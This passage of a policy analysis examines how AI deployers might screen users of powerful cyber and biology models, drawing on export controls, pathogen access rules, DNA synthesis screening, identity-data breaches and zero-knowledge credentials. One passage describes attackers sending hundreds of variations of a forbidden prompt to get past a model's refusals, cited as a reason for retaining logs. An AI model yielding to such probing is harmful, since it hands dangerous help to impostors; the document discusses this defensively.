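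The exporter also has to look for "red flags", signs that the buyer's story is false. Commerce's published examples include a customer who will not explain what the goods are for, a freight company named as the final destination, and a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. An exporter that cannot explain a red flag should hold the sale or apply for a license. Avoiding questions does not protect the exporter, just as it does not protect a data center's owner.

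If a sale needs a license, officials decide whether it goes ahead. Their default is generally to refuse a sale to a listed organization, but exporters can always apply (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

The exporter therefore handles routine cases and leaves the risky ones to the government. If AI companies copied this arrangement, OpenAI would check the six-person security firm itself and send the application to an official only if the firm looked suspicious or wanted an unusually dangerous model.

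Officials can review only a limited number of applications. In the 2023 fiscal year, the Commerce Department processed about 38,000 export license applications, or about 150 per working day. Applications took 38 days on average. The department denied about 2 percent and returned others without a decision. Exporters seldom apply for licenses they expect to be denied, so the low denial rate doesn't show that officials were lenient. If a million people a year applied to use restricted AI abilities and officials reviewed every application, they would have to process about 4,000 per working day.

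Licensing can also stall for reasons unrelated to the applicants. Reuters reported in August 2025 that turmoil at the Bureau of Industry and Security had left thousands of applications undecided, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. The exporters affected could not take their applications to a faster office.

### Clearing a customer in advance

The US Commerce Department created the Validated End-User program in 2007 to avoid repeatedly reviewing the same trusted customers. Officials examine a foreign company's business, compliance record, and willingness to admit US inspectors. If they approve the company, any US supplier can ship specified goods to specified sites of that company without a separate license. In October 2024, Commerce opened the program to data centers that wanted AI chips and asked applicants about their customers and security.

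This is close to a central registry because one approval satisfies many suppliers, but the approval covers only particular equipment and sites. A company cleared to receive one type of equipment at one factory still needs a license to send other controlled equipment to another factory. An AI registry could similarly clear the security firm for one category of cyber model without clearing it for biology models.

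Approving a customer takes a unanimous vote, and a majority can withdraw the approval, which is the reverse of the Entity List's voting rules. In both systems, a single department can block a decision in the customer's favor but not a restriction. This caution makes sense when a mistake could arm an adversary, but it would be harder to justify for a hospital that wants to scan its own software.

Approved status can also end when policy changes. The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix had it for factories in China, but in August 2025 Commerce announced that it would withdraw the approvals at the end of the year to close what it called a loophole. It expected about 1,000 more license applications a year as a result. It then gave both companies licenses for 2026, which let the factories keep receiving equipment but have to be renewed each year. The companies had four months to prepare,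 whereas Anthropic had to act on the June 2026 directive the same evening.

### New companies that are not on the list

A listed company can get around a list of names by setting up another company. Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its legally separate foreign subsidiaries, unless officials had listed those too. According to the Federal Register notice, the bureau kept having to issue new rules to add such subsidiaries, while listed companies could keep creating more.

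The bureau responded with the Affiliates Rule, which restricted any foreign company at least half owned by listed organizations. It borrowed the ownership test from the Treasury, which has long used it for financial sanctions.

| Who owns the foreign buyer | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| One listed company owns 50 percent | The restrictions apply automatically |
| Two listed companies own 30 and 25 percent | The restrictions apply, because the shares add up to 55 percent |
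| One listed company owns 49 percent | The exporter must treat the stake as a red flag and investigate |
| A listed company owns a share that the exporter cannot determine | The exporter must resolve the doubt, apply for a license or find an exemption |

Ownership can also pass through several companies. Under the Treasury's test, if a sanctioned company owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, the sanctions cover B too. The sanctioned company's economic share of B is only a quarter, but it may control B through A.

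The rule moved work from the government to exporters. Officials would no longer need to name every subsidiary, but the combined government screening list would no longer show everyone an exporter had to refuse. Exporters would have to research ownership themselves, often in countries where that information is hard to find, and they could be liable for mistakes made in good faith. The bureau suggested that commercial screening services could help, and argued that companies should already be doing this work to comply with Treasury sanctions.

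The Affiliates Rule was in force for only 42 days before the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) describes the suspension as part of a trade deal with China. The bureau later extended it until January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026), and DIGITIMES also links the extension to the trade truce (*US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule*, 2026). In December 2026, a listed company's new foreign subsidiary is therefore again outside the Entity List until officials name it.

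According to Thomson Reuters, the bureau estimated that the first suspension would reduce license applications by about 245. That is less than 1 percent of the 2023 total, so the rule would have added little to the government's workload. The estimate leaves out the time exporters would have spent researching owners and any sales they would have abandoned without applying.

An ownership test could also catch the impostor if he registered a new company after a ban, but only if the deployer could find out who owned it.

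The episode also shows how a government can suspend a screening rule in a foreign-policy negotiation before anyone knows how well the rule works. If a central registry of AI users excluded Chinese companies, it could become part of the next trade deal too.

### Fake servers for the inspectors

Smugglers can avoid the lists by ordering through a company that nobody has reason to list. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with doing this. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there in about three weeks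 of April and May 2025.

The manufacturer did check, but the defendants allegedly gave its compliance staff false documents that named the Southeast Asian company as the final user. When the manufacturer wanted to inspect the equipment in August 2025, they filled a warehouse with non-working replicas. They later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and a security camera recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels.

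One of those men, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro was not a defendant and had cut ties with all three men. Its co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges, Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

In a smaller case, the Houston company Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and his company falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million from China. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that front buyers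 claimed the chips were for customers who needed no license, and that workers in US warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN".

Sellers do stop some smugglers. In a second case linked to Super Micro servers, prosecutors accused two Americans and a Hong Kong national of planning to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports Nvidia's statement that the would-be smugglers failed its checks and received no chips from it. This is Nvidia's own account, and nobody knows how many other smugglers passed its checks.

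Commerce has responded by restricting whole countries. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips also introduced license requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to Morrison Foerster, Commerce cited the risk of diversion and exempted qualifying users headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. The requirements make it harder to use a Malaysian front company, but a Malaysian university with no connection to smuggling may now need a license too. This resembles a bank dropping a whole category of customers, but it is milder because the university can still apply.

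A buyer's US address is not conclusive either. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Such deals are not necessarily illegal, but they mean that a seller who knows only its immediate customer may not know who ends up with the chips.

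### Clearing people to handle pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program controls access to germs and toxins that could cause severe harm, such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it. In recent years it has covered somewhat more than 200 organizations and several thousand people.

An institution must register and appoint an official responsible for compliance. Each person who needs access to controlled pathogens then submits personal details and fingerprints, which the FBI checks against criminal, immigration and security records. US law bars several groups, including fugitives, people convicted of crimes punishable by more than a year in prison, and most citizens of countries the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. Officials may also refuse anyone they reasonably suspect of links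 to terrorism. Approval lasts up to three years, and anyone refused can appeal.

The institution controls what happens in the laboratory. It trains staff, locks up the samples, records who enters and decides which approved people a project needs. For the most dangerous agents, it must also judge whether a person is suitable and watch for worrying changes in their behavior. Federal inspectors visit to check the institution's work.

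Feldman and colleagues consider this a model for biological AI tools because the government controls the exclusion criteria and institutions decide who gets access. That slightly understates the government's role, since an institution cannot let anyone handle these agents without federal approval. The division of labor is still sensible, because the FBI answers a narrow question from records that a university cannot search, and the university judges whether the person has a good reason to be in the laboratory.

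Screening people with the narrow question can still lead to wrongful refusals. A nationality bar excludes honest scientists along with dangerous ones, and a criminal conviction may have nothing to do with biology. But people who are refused can at least find out what the legal grounds are, unlike most applicants an AI company rejects.

Background checks are less useful against a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the country's leading anthrax researchers. The government began assessing individuals only after the attacks, but Ivins kept his access under the new system for several more years.

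Approved people also make mistakes that criminal record checks would not prevent. In 2015, the US Army discovered that its Dugway laboratory in Utah had for years been sending out live anthrax that its staff believed was dead.

The program works partly because nobody can handle these agents without a laboratory, which belongs to an institution that officials can inspect. The six-person security firm needs only laptops. Feldman and colleagues suggest that institutions could sponsor outsiders who want to use a biological AI tool, and lose standing with the tool's host if the outsider misused the tool. A hospital could sponsor the firm in the same way. The hospital could reliably confirm that it had authorized tests of its own network, but it would know little about the firm's other work and might refuse to accept the risk.

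For the riskiest biological models, Feldman and colleagues would let the government vet individual researchers. The model's host would continue to monitor use, and a researcher's institution could still be the main judge of that researcher. They expect this to be the hardest of their proposals to carry out because it would need a permanent agency with enough staff and money.

### DNA suppliers decide for themselves

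A laboratory can order DNA by sending the sequence to a company that makes it. Suppliers that screen their orders compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for. They can then refuse the order, and US guidance encourages them to report suspicious orders to the FBI.

In an FBI-approved test made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six sent the fragments.

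A laboratory can lawfully buy such fragments, so this doesn't mean that 95 percent of suppliers broke the law. Some may have had reason to trust the customer. But 36 deliveries are too many to blame on one careless company, and improving only the worst supplier would change very little. By the weakest-link formula, a buyer with a 95 percent chance at each supplier would almost always succeed with at least one of two, even if the suppliers decided independently.

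NIST's accidental test in 2025 had a more encouraging result, but NIST was ordering as itself, and a follow-up question is not a refusal.

US rules have relied on the government's power as a funder. A framework issued in 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened orders and customers. It did not directly require suppliers to screen, so those that didn't could still sell to everyone else. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline and had still not issued a new version at the start of 2026. Meanwhile, the administration's AI Action Plan called for enforcement instead of reliance on suppliers' own statements, and for a way to share information about suspicious customers. In 2026, Feldman and colleagues still described stronger requirements as proposals. Senators introduced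 a bill early that year that would put a legal duty to screen on all suppliers.

The United Kingdom published its own screening guidance in October 2024 and also entered 2026 with a voluntary system.

### The three systems side by side

| | Export controls | Federal Select Agent Program | DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | Commerce and other departments | Congress and federal agencies | Suppliers, with government guidance |
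| Who verifies the customer | The exporter | The FBI checks records; the institution checks the person's role | The supplier |
| Who decides | Officials for licensed sales, the exporter for the rest | Officials approve each person; the institution grants daily access | The supplier |
| Who monitors use | Exporters and government inspectors, with occasional visits | The institution, with federal inspections | Usually nobody outside the customer's institution |
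| How others learn of a refusal | Restricted-party lists are public, but license denials are not | One federal decision applies at every institution | Suppliers have no general shared record |
| What went wrong | Front companies, false papers and replica servers | A suspected insider attack and live anthrax shipments | 36 of 38 suppliers sent fragments in the 2024 test |

The Select Agent Program has the strictest entry check and screens the fewest people. DNA suppliers handle far more customers with much less government involvement. The systems differ in size, and nobody has tested them against the same impostor, so we can't conclude that government checks work and private ones don't.

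### What would work for a service with millions of users

Checking names against restricted-party lists would carry over easily to AI. Software can compare millions of names at little cost, and AI companies would not need to write the lists. A government could also answer a narrow question about a person, as the FBI does for laboratories, without seeing what that person asked a model. But most users would tolerate the check only if the answer arrived within minutes, and the FBI's process was designed for thousands of people.

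Individual licensing would suit only a small group. Officials who can process 150 cases a day could review organizations that want the strongest cyber or biology models, but not everyone who wants help with a suspicious piece of code. A status like Validated End-User would reduce repeat reviews within that group. It would need an expiry date, like the three-year limit for laboratory workers, because a firm's owners and staff change.

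Most users could go through a process closer to DNA screening, in which the content of an order determines whether anyone asks about the customer. Someone using a model to write a wedding speech would not have to fill out a form. As in Wybitul's proposal, the system would first have to detect the sensitive requests.

Monitoring should work better for a remote service than for exported goods, because a deployer can see how its model is used, while an inspector who visits a warehouse sees only what the owner has put there. The deployer loses this advantage when someone downloads the model, so it could screen people more strictly for downloads than for online use. Carter and Butchello give the example of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. Anyone can use a version of it online, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download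 the weights.

The exporter's strict liability would be harder to apply to AI deployers. A server maker can spend weeks checking a $10 million order and pass the cost to the buyer. A deployer with millions of $20 subscriptions could not investigate each user, so if it were liable for every mistake, it would have good reason to refuse anyone who looked unusual. Liability for ignoring warning signs would give it less reason to turn away honest users, and would still let a regulator punish a company that chose not to check.

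## What does each arrangement do to privacy?

A deployer that may have to prove it investigated its users has reason to keep records about them. A thief might steal those records, or a government might use them for something other than screening. Someone might also link a person's name to the questions they asked a model.

### What screening collects and who holds it

To verify their identity with OpenAI or Anthropic, individuals photograph a government ID and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* tells organizations to have ready business documents, a tax or registration number and a description of how they will use the service. Users of biological tools may have to disclose more. Under Carter and Butchello's plan, users of the riskiest tools would document a specific project, and the host might contact a colleague who knows the details. Unpublished research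 plans are valuable to competitors, so they could attract thieves who have no interest in identity fraud.

| Record | If deployers screen | If compute providers screen | If a government registry screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID document and face scan | Each deployer's verification vendor | The provider or its vendor | The government or its contractor |
| Employer and business owners | Each deployer | The provider | The registry |
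| Purpose or research plans | Each deployer | The provider, in general terms | The registry, if it decides eligibility |
| Prompts and answers | The deployer or the customer's own cloud | Normally only the customer | The deployer, unless it must send copies |
| Approvals and refusals | Each deployer has its own | Each provider has its own | The registry has all of them |

The data in the first column is less scattered than it looks, because OpenAI and Anthropic both use the same vendor, Persona. Someone who applies to both companies gives Persona images of their face twice. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic decides how long to keep them and can open a record, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy the images.

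Compute providers would learn the least about what people ask AI models, since a customer who runs an open-weight model on rented chips can keep the prompts from the provider. But the broad identity checks that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have required providers to collect personal details from huge numbers of people renting ordinary servers.

### One large store or many small ones

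The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept the background investigation records of federal employees and contractors in one place. In June 2015, it discovered that someone had stolen them. According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, the stolen records included the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people. Of these people, 1.8 million had not applied for an investigation and were mostly applicants' spouses and partners. Some files also included investigators' interview findings and details of applicants' health, finances and criminal history.

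The thieves also took about 5.6 million people's fingerprints, five times the first estimate. OPM (2015) said criminals could do little with stolen fingerprints at the time, but that this might change as technology developed. The victims cannot replace their fingerprints, and applicants to an AI registry would have the same problem if their face scans leaked.

US intelligence officials named China as the leading suspect. A list of everyone cleared to use the strongest cyber and biology models would probably interest the same kind of thief, because it would identify people worth recruiting, blackmailing or hacking.

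The best-known recent leak from a private contractor was far smaller. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reports that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. The intruder got in through 5CA, a contractor that had used the photos to review age appeals, and then tried to extort money from Discord. AI companies face the same problem with appeals. If they delete users' documents immediately, they can't recheck them to correct a wrongful refusal, but any documents they keep could be stolen.

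Private stores of identity documents can also be very large. In September 2026, the verification firm IDScan confirmed a breach after a dark-web market advertised more than 153 million scans of US and Canadian driver's licenses (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*). Another report puts the total at 170 million documents (McConvey, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*), while IDScan's breach filing lists 13 million people (Gonzales, 2026, *IDScan Breach Filing*). The sellers had a motive to exaggerate, but even the lowest figure is almost 200 times the number in the Discord case.

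Persona has had no known theft of users' data, but in February 2026 researchers found nearly 2,500 files of its website code on an open server. According to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026), the files described 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that linked a person to terrorism or espionage. DL News reported that the researchers also alleged that Persona sent users' information directly to government agencies.

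Persona denies this. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) reports in a March update the company's response that the files exposed no personal data, that no customer uses all 269 checks, and that Persona works with no federal agency. One of the researchers, who publishes as vmfunc, complained that the chief executive's first reply did not mention a system called "openai-watchlistdb". The code is evidence of what Persona's software can do, but it doesn't prove that Persona ran every check on OpenAI's users or reported them to officials. Applicants still can't easily find out which checks a deployer has chosen.

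Splitting records among companies reduces the damage from a breach only if the companies hold records on different people. Suppose each database has a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the staff of the six-person security firm give their documents to four deployers that each keep a copy, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single registry. The registry would be a more tempting target, but its risk would have to be about four times as high before the separate copies were safer for the firm.

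On the other hand, a breach of the registry would expose everyone in it at once, along with every recorded refusal and suspicion. A vendor that serves all four deployers could end up holding almost as much data, even if nobody planned it.

### When officials want the records

US authorities can obtain much of what a company knows about a customer without a search warrant. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no constitutional right to privacy in the bank's records, because he had shared the information with the bank. The Court made an exception in 2018 for long-term records of a phone's location, but it has not decided how far the exception extends.

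The Stored Communications Act of 1986 adds some protection for people who use communication and remote computing services. Investigators can get a user's name, address and payment details with a subpoena, which usually needs no judge. They generally need a warrant to get the contents of messages, which a judge grants only on probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. Congress wrote the law with email and stored files in mind, and courts have not settled exactly how it applies to conversations with an AI model. In national security cases, the FBI can also demand basic subscriber details from communications companies without a judge's approval, and can often forbid the company to tell the customer.

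Anthropic's verification terms allow disclosure when the law requires it. Persona stores records in the United States or the EU, as its client chooses, but storing them outside the United States protects them only partly. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can use a warrant to obtain data that an American communications or cloud provider controls in another country.

Courts can also override a company's deletion schedule. In 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the order applied to new conversations for more than four months.

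If the government keeps the registry, officials don't have to ask a company for a user's file, so no company can contest an overly broad request or publish how many requests it receives. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to disclose what kinds of records they keep and restricts sharing those records without a person's consent. But it has exceptions for law enforcement, among others, and it protects only US citizens and permanent residents unless another law extends its rights to other applicants.

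Governments sometimes use records for purposes other than the one they were collected for. In 2025, the US tax agency agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration officials to help them find people. It handed over about 47,000 addresses before a federal judge blocked the arrangement that November. Officials could similarly use a government list of people who work on dangerous viruses to decide whose research to stop funding.

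One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that fear of this might keep some scientists from identifying themselves. One interview is not enough to tell how common the fear is, but it is plausible, because in 2025 the National Institutes of Health canceled many grants on subjects the new administration disfavored. A scientist who depends on federal money might avoid a useful model if the government also kept the list of its users.

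EU law restricts companies more tightly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must have a legal basis for collecting personal data, collect no more than it needs, use it only for purposes compatible with the original ones and delete it when it is no longer needed for them. The GDPR classes face scans used to identify people as especially sensitive and generally forbids them without explicit consent or another exception. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if people who refuse lose access to the model. Regulators would therefore probably expect a company to offer another way for users to verify their identity.

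Responsibility falls mainly on the "controller", the organization that decides why and how to use the data. Anthropic accepts that role for its verification records, and Persona says it is primarily a processor, which acts on its clients' behalf. A European applicant could ask Anthropic for a copy of their data and, in many cases, ask it to delete the data.

The GDPR also gives people a right to human review of some decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect them. In 2023, the EU's top court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A researcher whose job depends on a cyber model might argue the same about a vendor's risk score. That would be a problem for OpenAI, which says on its verification page that staff cannot manually override results.

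An EU government that ran a registry couldn't usually rely on applicants' consent to process their data, because people are seldom free to refuse the state. It would need a law that defined the registry's purpose, and the courts could strike down that law if it were disproportionate, as they did with public access to company ownership registers. But police and national security work largely falls outside the GDPR, so applicants' rights would depend partly on which agency used their data.

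### Linking a name to a question

Months of a user's prompts can reveal things a passport doesn't, such as which hospital they are testing for weaknesses, what they found and what they plan to publish. Deployers want to keep prompts for a while because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work.

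By default, OpenAI keeps its monitoring logs for software developers for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for its strongest models, with a temporary exemption for eligible business customers. Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones. A log they can't alter records each time they do.

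Both companies are trying to monitor use without holding readable copies. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores records in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Software looks for suspicious patterns across a period of use and warns the customer's staff, with no human review at Anthropic. This would help a bank if a criminal stole an employee's login, but it would be less useful if the customer were the impostor, because he would receive the warning about himself. Anthropic would then have to rely on its other safeguards to stop him.

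OpenAI's Private Safety Processing handles that case better. According to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026), automated systems examine related requests together, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any suspected misuse. It can then act without reading the prompts. A customer who appeals can choose to reveal them, so an honest firm may have to give up some privacy to clear its name.

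Individuals get less protection. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's system does not cover ordinary ChatGPT plans, so a freelance researcher who verifies with a passport and uses a personal subscription may leave records that are easier to read than a large bank's.

### Proving clearance without giving a name

A deployer often needs to know only that someone has clearance, not who they are. A portable credential can prove this without revealing the rest of the person's file:

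1. An issuer checks the applicant in the usual way, with documents and questions about purpose.
2. The issuer writes down the applicant's attributes, such as name, employer, access tier and expiry date, and signs them digitally. Only the issuer can make the signature, but anyone can check it with a public key, and changing an attribute makes it invalid.
3. The applicant, now the holder, stores the signed credential and a secret number on a phone or computer.
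4. A deployer asks for proof that the holder is cleared for a particular tier.
5. The holder's software reveals the tier and proves that it belongs to a valid, unexpired credential. The name and employer stay hidden.
6. The deployer checks the proof with the issuer's public key.

The deployer doesn't have to contact the issuer at the last step, whereas with an ordinary registry, each lookup could show officials which company a person had approached and when.

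A simple way to hide attributes is to scramble each one with its own random number and sign the list of scrambled values. The holder reveals one attribute and its random number. The deployer scrambles the two together and checks that the result is on the signed list. But the list and signature are the same each time, so two deployers that compared their records could recognize the same holder.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing the deployer that the holder has a valid signature without showing it. A small example, based on a method by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, shows how to prove knowledge of a secret without revealing it. The arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The holder's secret is x = 7, and the public value is y = 13, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 13.

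- The holder picks a random number, r = 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
- The deployer replies with a random challenge, c = 3.
- The holder calculates r + c × x = 4 + 21 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so the holder subtracts 22 and sends s = 3.
- The deployer checks that 2ˢ equals 16 × 13³. Both leave a remainder of 8, so the proof passes.

The check works because 2^(r + cx) = 2^r × (2^x)^c. The deployer cannot work back from s to x, because r is random and hidden. Someone who didn't know x could cheat by guessing the challenge before sending the first number, but with only a 1 in 11 chance of success. Anyone could break this example by trying all 11 possible secrets, so real systems use numbers far too large for that. They also prove more complicated statements, such as "I have this issuer's signature on a credential that includes the top cyber tier and expires after today."

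### One person, one pseudonym

If the proof revealed nothing else, a deployer couldn't tell whether two visits came from the same person, and a banned user could return. The holder's software can solve this by combining the secret number with the deployer's name to produce a pseudonym, and proving in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. The holder then has the same pseudonym on every visit to one deployer and a different one at each other deployer. China's identity service also hides names from websites, but there the state can trace a user's number to a person.

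*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related tool for telling people from bots online. An issuer would give each real person at most one credential, which the holder could use at different services without anyone being able to link those uses. The credential would not show that its holder was trustworthy, and the impostor could legitimately have one.

A personhood credential would mainly help screening by stopping repeat applications. A refused user who returned under ten false names would present the same pseudonym each time. OpenAI already lets each individual verify only one account or organization, but to enforce that rule, it or its vendor presumably has to keep something that identifies the person. A personhood credential could enforce the limit without a stored face or passport number, though someone with credentials from three issuers could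 still apply three times if a deployer accepted them all.

### Europe's digital wallet

The EU is preparing a version of this for the general public. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by late December 2026. Residents will be able to store official documents on their phones and share single facts from them, such as being over 18. Companies must register what data they intend to request. Using the wallet is voluntary, but banks and several other kinds of business will have to accept it from late 2027.

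The regulation calls for techniques that prevent tracking when a service doesn't need to know who the user is, but the technical design relied mainly on signed lists of scrambled attributes. In 2024, a group of cryptographers objected that this design would let companies link a person's visits, and recommended zero-knowledge credentials instead. A partial remedy is to issue each person a batch of credentials with different signatures and use each only once. Companies then can't link the credentials on their own, but they still could with the issuer's help.

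The wallet would not yet get anyone into a trusted access program, because OpenAI and Anthropic both require a physical document and reject digital IDs. A government wallet might prove a person's age or nationality, but somebody would still have to issue the attribute "cleared for the top cyber tier."

### Revoked, borrowed and stolen credentials

An issuer sometimes has to cancel a credential before it expires. It could issue credentials that last only a day and renew automatically, but an attacker might need only a few hours. Or it could publish a list of canceled credentials and have each holder prove in zero knowledge that theirs is not on it. That would be faster, but the issuer would have to know which credential to cancel, and a deployer that caught an impostor would know only the impostor's pseudonym.

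Tsang and colleagues described a way around this in 2007. The deployer puts the pseudonym from the abusive session on a shared list, and later users prove that their own secret did not produce any pseudonym on the list. Four deployers could then enforce one ban without learning the impostor's name. The proofs take longer as the list grows, and a mistaken ban would also apply at all four deployers.

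A credential also cannot show who is using it. An issuer can lock the secret number in a device like OpenAI's hardware keys, so a thief has to steal the device. To deter lending, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed in 2001 that all of a person's credentials be tied to one secret, so that lending the cyber credential also means lending access to a bank account. Neither measure stops a cleared researcher from taking a fee to type in an impostor's requests, though the deployer could notice that the requests didn't fit the researcher's usual work.

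### What unlinkability hides from deployers

Cryptographers call a credential "unlinkable" when nobody can tell that two uses of it came from the same person. Unlinkability protects an impostor who splits an attack between two companies' models as much as it protects an honest scientist who doesn't want four companies to combine their records.

Within a single company, pseudonyms may actually improve detection. Anthropic says that serious misuse can be spread across several accounts, and one pseudonym per person would show that the accounts belonged together. Across companies, designers have to choose how much to reveal:

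| How long and where a pseudonym lasts | What deployers could detect together | What they could learn about an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, but different at each deployer | Almost nothing, without other clues | Only what the user does at each company |
| The same at all deployers, replaced monthly | An attack split between companies within a month | A month of activity, under a pseudonym |
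| The same at all deployers, permanent | Campaigns that last for months or years | A complete history, which one mistake could tie to a name |

Deployers could use a monthly shared pseudonym for the strongest cyber and biology models and separate pseudonyms for everything else. Users would then lose the most privacy where a missed attack would do the most harm, and far fewer people would be affected than if the shared pseudonym covered every model. The credential could also carry an encrypted copy of the user's name, so that investigators could identify an attacker after a serious incident. A court or independent body would hold the key, and users would have to trust it.

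The cryptography hides only what is in the credential. A payment card, an internet address or a prompt that names the hospital under test could identify the six-person firm anyway. If only a handful of organizations in a country had clearance for the strongest model, even proof of that clearance would considerably narrow down who the user could be.

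## Can checks be shared without one central register?

A portable credential lets several deployers rely on one check. Someone still has to carry out that check, answer for its mistakes, and warn those deployers when a cleared user turns out to be dangerous. The user's own institution, an independent reviewer, or a platform that hosts many developers' models could do much of this work. Deployers could also keep separate checks and exchange warnings.

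### Institutions that vouch for their own people

Feldman and colleagues propose a three-tier plan for biological AI tools. In the first tier, researchers apply through their own university or company, which vouches for them, rather than directly to the tool's host. The host would require more from an institution whose researchers want to design whole genomes than from one whose researchers want to use a small protein model.

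Two further tiers operate after admission. Software compares each generated sequence with known pathogens and toxins, and the host can freeze a suspicious result until someone reviews it. The host also adds up weaker signals over time, such as repeated flagged results, and a person reviews the account when the total passes a threshold.

If an institution repeatedly vouches for users who cause trouble, a host can penalize it by cutting off everyone who works there, rather than by imposing a fine. That gives a university a strong reason to vet its staff, but 500 honest researchers could lose access to a tool because of two dishonest colleagues.

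The shared exclusion list makes this penalty more severe. Feldman and colleagues expect an institution that loses the major hosts' trust to lose access to nearly all such tools. But they leave review deadlines and appeals to each host, which is a serious gap when one host's decision can affect a user's access everywhere.

The plan's main weakness is that an institution could be fake or compromised. Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution, and that a researcher with a genuine post could slowly probe a tool's limits. They point out that banks have ways to find out who owns or controls a complex company. US banks have to do this without the ownership register they had hoped to use.

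For the riskiest models, the Department of Energy or the CDC could vet individual researchers, much as under the Federal Select Agent Program. Feldman and colleagues also suggest that agencies such as the National Institutes of Health make a vouching system a condition of research grants, which would probably not need a new law. These conditions would cover most universities but not the six-person security firm, which has no grants.

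### One human review that several providers accept

Chew replaces the institution's endorsement with a credential called KYR-Bio. It is a prototype from an April 2026 hackathon, and all its applicants are invented. Software helps organize the applicant's evidence, but a human reviewer makes the decision. The reviewer assigns one of three trust levels and lists the activities the applicant may carry out, which can be fewer than the applicant requested.

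When a provider receives the credential, it checks that the credential comes from a trusted issuer, is still valid, belongs to the person presenting it and covers the requested activity. The credential saves the provider from repeating the first review, but the provider still applies its own rules and can admit the user, refuse them or ask for a manual review.

The prototype handled all eight invented applicants and all 22 test cases for checking credentials as Chew intended. One applicant was a laboratory in the Global South with unusual but acceptable evidence. Another made inconsistent claims about their organization, and the system referred that case for further review. Chew acknowledges that these tests show only that the software follows its rules, and that real applicants might get the wrong decision.

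The prototype doesn't settle who would be liable for an attack. The issuer vouches for the facts it reviewed, while the provider decides whether to grant access, so each could blame the other. Chew leaves the rules for choosing trustworthy issuers to future work. Until someone writes them, the main danger is that an impostor who deceives one reviewer can use the credential at several providers. A legitimate holder might also sell the use of a credential or give it up under threat.

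### A platform that hosts many developers' models

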